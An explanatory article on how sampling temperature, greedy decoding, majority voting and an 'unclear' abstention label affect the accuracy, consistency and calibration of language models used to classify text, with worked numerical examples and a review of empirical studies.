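# Sampling temperature, overconfidence and the "unclear" label when language models classify text

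## What does a language model do when it is asked for a label?

Text classification means giving each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or true or false. For a long time, this required human coders or smaller programs trained on thousands of human-labelled examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it from a written instruction alone. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) list business plans, investor pitches and corporate disclosures among the texts that management scholars now use models to label. They compare the model to a human coder who follows a codebook, except that the model's output is probabilistic.

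### From prompt to label

Suppose Arnfeld is a small town, and a language model's training text contained very little about it. A user writes a prompt (the model's input text) that gives the claim "The bridge at Arnfeld closed for repairs in March 2019" and asks for one word in reply: "true", "false" or "unclear".

Software first splits the input into tokens, each "roughly a short word or a piece of a word" (Akimitsu, 2026, *Wrong and More Confident*). The model uses this sequence to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones, so a function called the softmax converts them into positive probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result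 by the total. A decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loop as the way a model produces all its text. A one-word label is produced the same way, in very few steps.

For the bridge, the scores for the first token of the reply might look like this, with every other token scoring so low that its share rounds to zero.

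| First token | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Probability | Share among the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "false" | 3.0 | 20.1 | 59% | 62% |
| "true" | 2.2 | 9.0 | 26% | 28% |
| "unclear" | 1.2 | 3.3 | 10% | 10% |
| "The" | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5% | – |

The last column is the label distribution: the probabilities that the model gives to each allowed label for this one item. To get it, one drops the tokens that are not labels and rescales the rest. (Real cases are messier. A label may take up several tokens, whose probabilities one then has to multiply, and "True" and "true" are different tokens with different scores. Researchers often avoid the problem by turning the labels into lettered options and reading the probabilities of the letters.)

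The reply depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so the reply to the bridge prompt is "false" every time. A sampling decoder draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, in a similar example with four candidate tokens, that such a decoder can return a token other than the most probable one. A hundred runs of the bridge prompt should give about 59 replies of "false", 26 of "true", 10 of "unclear" and 5 that start a sentence with "The".

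The sampling temperature is the number by which the software divides all the logits before applying the softmax and drawing a token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, and higher values spread it more evenly. Because division by zero is undefined, "temperature zero" means greedy decoding, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) derives as the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Repeated runs should then give identical results, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds "at least theoretically", for reasons explained below.

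In the last step, ordinary software has to convert the reply into a label. In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a fact-checking prompt with these same three labels. They converted the replies to lowercase, stripped known prefixes and matched the remaining text to the nearest accepted label. A script like this will assign a label even when the reply was not a label. The alternative is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. It guarantees a well-formed answer, but Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, stress that it does not make the probability behind the answer meaningful.

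"True" and "false" are definitive labels because they take a position on the claim. A model abstains when it chooses "unclear", "unknown" or an equivalent. In the table, "unclear" is just another token that can be drawn. The procedure doesn't check whether the evidence for "false" is good enough, and it doesn't default to "unclear" when "true" and "false" have similar probabilities. A model can learn in training to give "unclear" a high score in such cases, but the softmax doesn't do this by itself.

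### When reasoning comes before the label

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user. The loop stays the same, but the label now comes after hundreds or thousands of other tokens, all of which affect its score. If the reasoning about Arnfeld mentions a news report of a closed bridge, "true" may be almost certain when the model reaches the answer. On another run, the reasoning may not mention that report, and "false" may be almost certain instead.

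When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of a label given only the prompt is the chance of writing each possible reasoning text times the chance of the label after that text, summed over all the texts. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out this sum and notes that it differs from the probability the model gives when it answers at once. A label's score in a single run can hide the model's doubt. Suppose that the model's reasoning has a 70% chance of leading to "false" and a 30% chance of leading to "true", and that the label is practically settled once the reasoning is written. The final token of any single run then has a probability near 100%, even though about 70% of repeated runs give "false" and 30% give "true".

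Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning text. They used seven open reasoning models and sets of short language-inference questions, each labelled by 100 people, with plenty of disagreement. They had models answer after reading reasoning written by another model. On the set they analysed most closely, the model that wrote the text accounted for about 99% of the variance in accuracy between pairings of writer and reader. But the distance between the rest of the label distribution and the spread of human answers depended mainly on the model that read the text, which accounted for 83% of the variance.

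Chen and colleagues also cut the reasoning into ten parts and asked for an answer after each. The text explained only 18% of the variance in accuracy after seven parts, 65% after nine, and nearly all of it after the last. A plausible explanation is that reasoning tends to end with an explicit conclusion, which the label then repeats, though they offer only anecdotal support for this. If so, the final label distribution is a poor guide to how close the decision was earlier in the reasoning.

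Users also have less control over the temperature of these models. Akimitsu reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family does not support the setting, and that DeepSeek R1 accepts a value but ignores it. A gateway service that passes requests to many models accepted a temperature for GPT-5.5 without an error message, so a researcher could easily believe the setting had worked. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and a restriction on sampling parameters carries over from the earlier Claude Opus 5.

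### Consistency, accuracy, confidence and calibration

These four words describe different things, and discussions of temperature tend to run them together.

Consistency means getting the same label for the same item on every run, with the model and the prompt unchanged. Researchers measure it by repeating the task. *LLM4Trust* (2026), for instance, runs each task five times and reports the share of items on which the outputs were not all identical, so one differing answer marks an item as inconsistent. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of labels that are correct, consistency can be measured without an answer key.

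If a classifier labels every claim containing a number "true", running it five times on ten false claims with numbers in them gives fifty "true" labels, all wrong. The classifier is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy on these claims is zero, and another thousand runs would not change either figure.

A model can become less accurate while its answers stay just as consistent. Akimitsu gave 38 models sixty graduate-level economics problems, five times each at temperature zero, with and without an irrelevant passage added to the text. Where the prompt did not ask for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 0.552 to 0.436. The consistency score, on which 1 means the same answer all five times, was 0.860 without the passage and 0.867 with it. These were worked problems, not labelling tasks, but the same risk applies to labelling, because someone who checked only the consistency score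 would have missed the loss of about a fifth of the correct answers. The scores also show that temperature zero did not make the answers fully repeatable. In pilot runs, DeepSeek R1, on which the temperature setting has no effect, changed its answer in about one case in five. Gemini 2.0 Flash, on which the setting does work, was more consistent but still not perfectly so.

Camuffo and colleagues borrow a rule from research on human coders that reliability is a prerequisite for validity. A measurement that changes every time cannot be trusted, but one that stays the same is not necessarily valid. With greedy decoding, agreement between runs is not even good evidence of a clear case, because the model returns "false" every time whether its label distribution is 62%, 28% and 10% or 99%, 1% and 0%. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), on labelling distorted patterns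 of thought in text, avoids temperature zero for this reason and calls agreement at that setting "trivially consistent". Its experiments sampled at 0.5 and 0.7 so that agreement between runs would be informative.

Confidence is a number meant to express how likely a label is to be right. It can be the label's share in the label distribution, which is 62% for the bridge claim, or a figure the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Software can act on this number. In the set-up that Rafe and Das study, a program accepts the top option if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. With a threshold of 70%, the bridge claim would go to a person, even though the model labelled it "false", not "unclear".

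Such a threshold is only as good as the numbers it is applied to, so calibration matters. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident. Measuring calibration takes a group of labels with known answers, because a single label is simply right or wrong. Good calibration does not imply high accuracy. A classifier that chooses between "true" and "false" by coin flip and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Consistency is also separate from calibration, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which examines how models put likelihoods into words, plots consistency and calibration against temperature separately.

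### Coverage and the scoring of "unclear"

When a classifier is allowed to abstain, evaluating it requires both its accuracy and its coverage, the share of items that get a definitive label. Evaluators also have to decide how to score "unclear" answers when every claim in the test set is either true or false.

Suppose a model labels 100 such claims. It has decent evidence on 80 of them and would get 70 of those right. It has no evidence on the other 20, so it would guess and get 10 right by chance. The table compares the results without an "unclear" option, with "unclear" on exactly those 20 claims, and with "unclear" on 20 claims picked at random.

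| Use of "unclear" | Right | Wrong | "Unclear" | Coverage | Accuracy if "unclear" is an error | Accuracy if "unclear" is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| On the 20 coin flips | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 70% | 87.5% |
| On 20 random claims | 64 | 16 | 20 | 80% | 64% | 80% |

If "unclear" counts as an error, the well-aimed abstentions lower the score by ten points, because the model gives up its ten lucky guesses. If "unclear" answers are left out, the same abstentions raise the score by seven and a half points. The stricter score is always the looser one multiplied by the coverage (0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70). Neither is safe to quote alone, because a model can raise its strict score by guessing, and it could get a perfect loose score by answering a single easy claim correctly and abstaining on the other 99. Mirza and colleagues counted "unclear"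 as wrong in their main results and reported the definitive verdicts separately.

When the abstentions were random, coverage fell by as much as it did with the well-aimed abstentions, but the remaining labels were no more accurate than before. An "unclear" option makes the definitive labels more accurate only if the model uses it on items that it would otherwise get wrong more often than the rest.

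People who set up a classifier of this kind often hope that a lower temperature will give more correct labels. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) calls temperature zero "a common recommendation" for getting deterministic outputs, and people can easily come to expect better outputs too, if they assume that a random draw can only replace the model's best guess with a worse one. They also often hope that the model will label doubtful items "unclear", including the claim about the bridge at Arnfeld, and use "true" and "false" only for claims it has some basis for judging.

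## What does changing the temperature do to the chosen label?

Let z_i be the logit of label i and T the sampling temperature. Leaving aside tokens that are not labels, the probability that the decoder draws label i is

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(x) means *e* to the power x and the sum in the denominator runs over all the labels. Suppose label a has a higher logit than label b. Dividing both logits by the same positive number keeps a's logit the higher of the two, and exp turns a larger number into a larger result, so a also has the higher probability. The order of the labels is therefore the same at every positive T. A classifier that always returns its top label has the same accuracy at every temperature, as Mattei and Loureiro point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a study of the mathematics behind this formula. (Statisticians use the same formula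 with a T fitted on labelled data to correct a model's confidence, which is a separate matter because nothing is drawn.)

Temperature changes how far apart the labels' probabilities are. The denominators cancel in the ratio p_a / p_b, which leaves exp((z_a − z_b) / T), so halving T squares the ratio. A label that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 is four times as likely at 0.5 and 32 times as likely at 0.2. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, stress that this transformation "contains no validity signal". Lowering T widens the top label's lead in the same way whether that label is right or wrong.

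### Which labels gain and which lose

Write β for 1/T, which rises as the temperature falls, and Z for the sum in the denominator. Then ln p_i = βz_i − ln Z. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is Σ_j p_j z_j, which is the mean score m, with each label weighted by its current probability. So ln p_i changes at the rate z_i − m, and p_i itself at the rate

dp_i / dβ = p_i (z_i − m).

When the temperature falls, labels that score above the probability-weighted mean gain probability from labels that score below it. The top label never loses probability because its score can't be below the mean, and likewise the bottom label never gains any. A label in between can gain or lose, because the mean rises as the top label gains probability.

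Suppose a model reads the claim "The library at Arnfeld opened in 1962", and its label distribution at T = 1 is 0.50 for "true", 0.30 for "unclear" and 0.20 for "false". Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the distribution at another temperature T, without requiring the logits. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their total of 0.38 gives the third row below.

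| Temperature | "true" | "unclear" | "false" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 85% |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In a hundred runs, the model abstains about 30 times at T = 1, about seven times at T = 0.2, and never at T = 0. It has the same information about the library at every temperature. The derivative predicts the direction of the change. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and their weighted mean is −1.03. Only "true" lies above that mean, so only "true" becomes more likely as the temperature falls.

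The last column measures consistency, which increases from each row to the next. Skobelev and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution, lowering the temperature never reduces the chance that two independent draws match.

Lowering the temperature eventually removes "unclear" wherever it is the runner-up, though the temperature may have to be close to zero. If "true" has a probability of 0.45, "unclear" 0.44 and "false" 0.11, "unclear" first rises to 0.47 at T = 0.5, because its score is above the mean and it gains probability from "false". It is back at 0.44 at T = 0.1, falls to 0.10 at T = 0.01 and reaches zero at T = 0. If two labels are exactly tied, the result at T = 0 depends on the software. *The Token Not Taken* says that the mathematical limit splits the probability evenly between the tied tokens, but practical greedy decoding typically picks the one with the lowest index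 in the vocabulary. A tie between "true" and "unclear" would then produce the same label every time, for a reason unrelated to the claim.

The formula has no built-in bias against abstaining. If "unclear" has 0.40, "true" 0.35 and "false" 0.25, greedy decoding always returns "unclear", while sampling at T = 1 returns "true" or "false" in 60% of runs. Across a whole data set, lowering the temperature can increase or decrease the number of abstentions. If 50 claims have the library's distribution and another 50 have 0.50 for "unclear", 0.30 for "true" and 0.20 for "false", the model abstains on about 40 of the 100 at T = 1 and on exactly 50 at T = 0. Mattei and Loureiro warn more generally that lowering the temperature concentrates the distribution for each item but can have unexpected effects on the proportions of the labels over all items.

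So no temperature will make a model usually label the library claim "unclear". If a careful human coder would call the claim unclear, the model has ranked the labels in the wrong order, and even a very high temperature would only bring the probability of each of the three labels close to one third.

Temperature doesn't change the order of the labels within one item, but it can change the order of different items by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. The first image has a probability of 0.45 for its top class and 0.40 for the next. The second has 0.40 for its top class and 0.20 for each of the others. At T = 1 the classifier is more confident about the first image. At T = 0.3 the top class has 0.59 in the first image and 0.77 in the second, because the second image has no other class close to its top one. A program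 that sends the least confident items to a person could therefore pick different items at different temperatures.

### Accuracy at zero and at one

Suppose a model labels 100 claims as "true" or "false", with no "unclear" option. It gives the right label the higher probability on 80 of them, and the more probable label has the same probability q on every claim. Sampling one label per claim then gets 80 × q + 20 × (1 − q) claims right on average. With q = 0.9, that is 72 + 2 = 74.

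| Temperature | Accuracy if the top label has 0.90 at T = 1 | Accuracy if the top label has 0.99 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| 0.5 | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| 0 (greedy) | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Lowering the temperature can help, but the gain depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Going from T = 1 to zero gains six points if the model gives its top label a probability of 0.90, but only 0.6 points if it gives that label 0.99. The smaller gain may be more typical, since *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) cites research showing that language models tend to produce overly concentrated probabilities.

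Accuracy also stops at 80%, because at temperature zero the model mislabels the same 20 claims in every run. At T = 1 with q = 0.9, each of those claims gets its right label in one run out of ten. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the chance that two runs agree on a claim from 82% to 100%, which is three times the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

Greedy decoding (T = 0) can lower accuracy on a hard data set. If the model ranked the right label first for only 40 of the 100 claims, greedy decoding would get 40 right. A run at T = 1 would get 42 right, 36 from those 40 claims and 6 from the other 60.

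### Voting over many samples

Some researchers leave the temperature at 1, run the same prompt many times and keep the most common label. For a one-token label, this is a slow way to get the label that greedy decoding returns in a single run. Every run draws from the same distribution, so as the runs add up, each label's share approaches its probability, and the most common label is then the most probable one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the vote converges this way whenever one answer is more probable than every other.

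The number of votes needed to return the top label reliably depends on its lead over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with k labels, n votes and a lead of γ, the vote returns the top label with probability at least 1 − (k − 1) × exp(−nγ² / 2). The library claim has three labels and a lead of 0.20, so 300 votes return "true" with at least 99.5% probability.

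In the example with 100 claims and q = 0.9, a single run at T = 1 gets 74 right on average, a vote over three runs gets 78.3, and a vote over five gets 79.5. The limit is again 80. On the 20 claims where the wrong label is on top, voting lowers the expected number of right labels from 2 with a single run to about 0.2 with five. Voting amplifies the most common answer (the mode) whether it is right or wrong, and *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls it a "mode amplifier".

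### Why reasoning breaks the argument

All of this assumes that every run draws its label from the same distribution. When a model reasons first, the distribution differs from run to run, and the probability of a label given only the prompt is the sum described earlier:

P(label) = Σ_r P(r) × P(label after r)

where r stands for a reasoning text. Temperature acts on each token along the way. It does not act on the sum, and so the label that greedy decoding reaches need not be the one with the largest sum.

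Suppose the model can start its reasoning about the library in three ways. It starts from the date on a plaque with probability 0.40, from a council record with probability 0.35, and from a newspaper with probability 0.25. Starting from the plaque always leads to "true", and the other two starts lead to "false".

| Temperature | Plaque → "true" | Council record → "false" | Newspaper → "false" | Total for "false" |
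|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three openings keep the same order of probability at every temperature, but the more likely label switches from "false" to "true" somewhere between T = 0.5 and T = 0.2. A vote over many runs at T = 1 therefore gives "false", while greedy decoding gives "true". These results summarize what the model might write in different ways, and neither shows when the library opened.

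Lowering the temperature token by token doesn't reliably find the most probable text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that it does a common misconception and gives a counterexample with two-token texts. One first token leads to a single continuation with a weight of 0.40, and another leads to two continuations with weights of 0.25 each. Lowering the temperature favours the second token because its total is higher (0.50 against 0.40), even though the most probable complete text starts with the first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in longer reasoning, where greedy decoding often follows a path that has little support among the sampled ones and misses correct solutions that sampling would find.

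Lower temperatures usually make labels more consistent, but the proof of this for a single token does not extend to replies of several tokens. Skobelev and colleagues describe a model that stops immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues with one of a hundred equally likely endings. Two of its replies match about 16% of the time. Raising the temperature brings the choice between stopping and continuing closer to an even split, so the model stops immediately more often and the chance of a match rises towards 25%.

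Voting estimates the sum over reasoning texts, which a single run does not show. Researchers call the method self-consistency, and *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes it as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from random draws) of the model's distribution over answers. Bay and Yearick analysed existing records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, attempting each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times at temperature 0.8. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right on 45% of the problems after about 64 attempts and hardly improved after that, although at least one attempt was right on 88% of them.

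That improvement of 18 points would be hard to repeat with "true" and "false". In more than half of the problems that the vote got right, the model was right in fewer than half of its attempts. The right answer still won because the wrong answers were spread over many different numbers. With only two labels, all the errors fall on the same wrong label, so a right label with less than half the probability loses the vote. A third label lets the errors spread out only a little.

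It is also hard to tell in advance where voting will help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample. The vote was less accurate on most of the questions. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty identified the questions worth voting on.

A simpler remedy is to ask for the label first, so that the wording of an explanation can't influence it. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza give the example of a prompt that asks for a stock market forecast after an interest rate cut, ending in "positive" or "negative". A model that would say "positive" if it answered immediately may happen to begin with "While", which makes a reservation more likely and can steer the forecast to "negative". They recommend asking for a short answer from a fixed list early in the response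 and keeping any explanation separate, but acknowledge that accurate intermediate reasoning can improve the final answer.

### Reading the probabilities instead of counting labels

Drawing one label at a time is a wasteful way to learn how a model divides its probability among the labels, because the software computes the exact probabilities before the first draw. For the library claim, a hundred runs at T = 1 estimate the 0.50 probability of "true" with a standard error of five percentage points.

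Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, work out the benefit of recording that figure. Their method finds the token that determines which option a reply gives and records the label distribution there. They call this distribution "model belief", without taking a view on whether models have beliefs, and compare it with "model choice", the option the model names.

They prove that at T = 1, with no tokens excluded from the draw, an option's average recorded probability equals the chance that the model names it. Given the words before the deciding token, the recorded probability is exactly that chance, and averaging over all possible opening words preserves the equality. The recorded probabilities also vary less from run to run than the named labels do, because they leave out the randomness of drawing the deciding token.

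In their experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. With 1,000 runs at each of the 16 prices, the share of Pampers was almost the same whether it was calculated from the model's probabilities or by counting the brands it named. The variance between runs, averaged over the prices, was 0.0046 for the probabilities and 0.1109 for the named brands, so counting would take about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision. In a later check with GPT-5.2, using the probabilities still took only about a sixth as many runs as counting.

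Sun and Zhang also varied the temperature at one price, 31 cents. Below T = 1, the model named the leading brand more often than at T = 1, as the formula predicts. Above T = 1, the brands' shares became more even. Someone who lowers the temperature to get steadier labels will therefore underestimate the model's uncertainty if they estimate it by counting those labels. Even at a temperature of zero, the recorded probabilities varied between runs, which Sun and Zhang suggest may come from the internal workings of OpenAI's service.

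When the labels are numbers, the probabilities can also give a better answer than the top label. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had models grade texts and compared the most probable grade with the average of all grades, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The labels "true" and "false" have no midpoint unless a researcher treats "unclear" as one.

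For a model that reasons at length, reading the probabilities of the final label may help very little. The variances in the proof are equal when the option is already certain at the deciding token, as it often is after a long chain of reasoning, so measuring the model's doubt still takes repeated runs. Sun and Zhang also used the model's own choices over 1,000 runs as their standard of comparison, so their result concerns how precisely one can measure a model's label distribution, not whether its most likely label is correct.

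## Does a lower temperature make labels more accurate?

A lower temperature usually makes little difference to accuracy. In most experiments that compare temperatures between 0 and 1, accuracy changes by a point or two, and the lower setting is not always better. The exceptions are mostly small models, some of which lose around ten points or more by T = 1. At higher temperatures, many models stop giving usable answers.

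### The evidence from 0 to 1

By early 2024, many guides recommended a low temperature for factual work, but Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, noted that they rarely cited evidence. Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, multiple-choice questions from ten exams in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. In the largest test, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, reasoning step by step before each answer. Its accuracy stayed nearly the same (p = 0.403, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least as large in about 40% of such tests). They also tried higher temperatures on a set of 100 questions. Accuracy began to drop above T = 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent.

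Two of the ten exams, one on analytical reasoning for law school and one on school mathematics, did show significant differences. At T = 0 (greedy decoding), GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right in all of its attempts or in none, while at 0.1 and above its results were more mixed. Its accuracy on individual questions therefore changed with the temperature, but its average on each exam stayed about the same.

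The statistical test could easily have missed a small effect, though. It treats the questions at each temperature as a separate sample, but they were the same questions every time. The large differences between easy and hard questions then count as noise and can hide a change of a point or two. On the 100-question exam, seven of the nine models had p-values above 0.95, which would be unlikely if the test had suited the data.

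*Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (Wen, Crowe and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on a task closer to everyday labelling, which was to decide whether each of 1,000 messages touched on a sensitive topic such as self-harm or abuse. At T = 0, accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 99.5%. Temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 made no significant difference, but with only three runs per setting, the test was very unlikely to detect one. GPT-4o's test statistic was 6.0, the highest value possible with three runs at three temperatures, and even that gave a p-value of 0.05. The three temperatures must have ranked in the same order in every run, although GPT-4o scored well at all of them.

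*The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* (Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of temperatures. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini classified 900 medical abstracts by whether they reported a randomised trial, at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. Among replies in the right format, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 96.1% at every temperature. This stability implies that, for most abstracts, GPT-4o gave its top label a probability much closer to 1 than 0.99. A label with a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 has only about 0.91 at T = 2, so a model with such probabilities would have mislabelled about eight more abstracts in every hundred at T = 2 than at T = 1.

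High temperatures instead made some replies unreadable. Every reply was readable up to T = 1.25, but only 93.3% were at T = 2. Counting unreadable replies as errors lowers GPT-4o's accuracy at T = 2 from 95.7% to 89.3%. In a second task, the models had to extract the number of people in each trial. The share of GPT-4o's readable answers that came within 1% of the true number rose from 94.1% at T = 0 to 95.3% at T = 2, but readable answers fell from 98.7% of the total to 89.2%. Windisch and colleagues suspect that the harder abstracts were more likely to produce nonsense, which would have left an easier set to score.

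Newer models show the same stability on a different task. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which published sources disagree, such as a person's birth date. A complete answer had to include all the published versions. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the share of complete answers from four open models changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Pan, Lu and colleagues tested this change using only the questions that a model answered completely at one temperature but not the other, which avoids the weakness in Renze and Guven's test, and found no significant difference (p ≥ 0.53). Failed answers were slightly less common at T = 0 in three of the four models, by up to 1.4 points. Because the task was free recall judged by another model, the results are only indirect evidence about labelling.

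### When the model never gives an answer

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering school mathematics problems from GSM8K and ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

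La Rosa counted wrong answers separately from replies that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer. In all six fragile models, the share of these failed replies rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell. One reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, started with a sensible calculation of gross profit and ended in unrelated words.

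Long replies are more vulnerable to a high temperature because each sampled token is another chance for an error. A higher temperature makes the decoder more likely to pick one of the many tokens that make no sense at that point, and the rest of the reply can then become incoherent. Suppose that each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the reply. A one-token label would then be ruined about once in a thousand runs. A reply of 212 tokens, the median length for GSM8K, would avoid this about 81% of the time, and one of 398 tokens, the median for MMLU-Pro, about 67% of the time.

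The results fit this explanation. Four of the six fragile models lost much more accuracy on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where the replies were shorter. La Rosa also tried truncation samplers, which discard the least likely tokens before each draw. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B got 7% of the MMLU-Pro questions right with plain sampling and 49% with the best truncation sampler.

When a model's output breaks down, a truncation sampler, a shorter reply or a slightly lower temperature can restore the answer it would otherwise have given. None of these corrects a wrong label that results from the model ranking "false" above "true" for a true claim.

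Scoring software can count incoherent replies as ordinary wrong answers. For GSM8K, the software used the last number in the text when a reply lacked the required final sentence. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so many breakdowns were scored as wrong answers. The label-matching script of Mirza and colleagues could also turn nonsense into a "true" or "false" label.

Breakdowns are easy to detect without an answer key by counting the replies that reach the length limit or lack a proper label, but some of the replies counted this way are not breakdowns. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 read a sample of 152 replies, and 15 of the 26 counted as having no readable answer contained a clear answer in an unexpected form. The sample also included 16 replies from Llama-3.1-8B that had reached the length limit. All eight from T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning that ran out of space, and all eight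 from T = 1.3 were incoherent.

### Models that do better at low temperatures

La Rosa also ran ten of the models with greedy decoding, which allows a direct comparison with T = 1. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that seven of these models got right with plain sampling.

| Model | Greedy (T = 0) | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
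| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 14 points higher with greedy decoding than at T = 1, and Hermes-3-8B scored nine points higher. Qwen3-4B's score barely changed, and Gemma-3-12B's fell. The test had only 50 questions, all about business, so differences of a few points mean little. A second run of Hermes-3-8B at T = 1 scored 36%, nearly seven points below the figure in the table.

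Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at higher temperatures mostly because its replies broke down. In the version with the most precise weights, accuracy fell from 48% at T = 0.7 to 38% at T = 1, while replies without a readable answer rose from 19% to 32%. The share of readable but wrong answers did not increase. Even at T = 1.3, the few replies that ended properly were right as often as replies from greedy decoding to the same questions.

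Hermes-3-8B and Mistral-7B, by contrast, were wrong more often at T = 1.3 even when their replies were complete and readable. The replies that Hermes-3-8B finished properly were right 48% of the time, against 64% for greedy decoding on the same questions. For Mistral-7B the figures were 25% and 46%. This would be expected if sampling often replaced a better answer with a less likely one. The models reasoned before answering, so the extra errors could have come from a flat distribution over the ten options or from an unlucky sample earlier in the text.

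Lower temperatures also generally gave more accurate labels in a study of moral judgments. In *Beyond Labels*, Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, meaning that they trained the existing models further on examples of the task. The examples were about 4,500 statements, each with a label, "ethical" or "unethical", and a reason written by a person. Both models were most accurate at 0.1, the lowest of the five temperatures tested (0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 and 1.9), where Llama-2 labelled 89.4% of the 500 test statements correctly and Mistral 82.2%.

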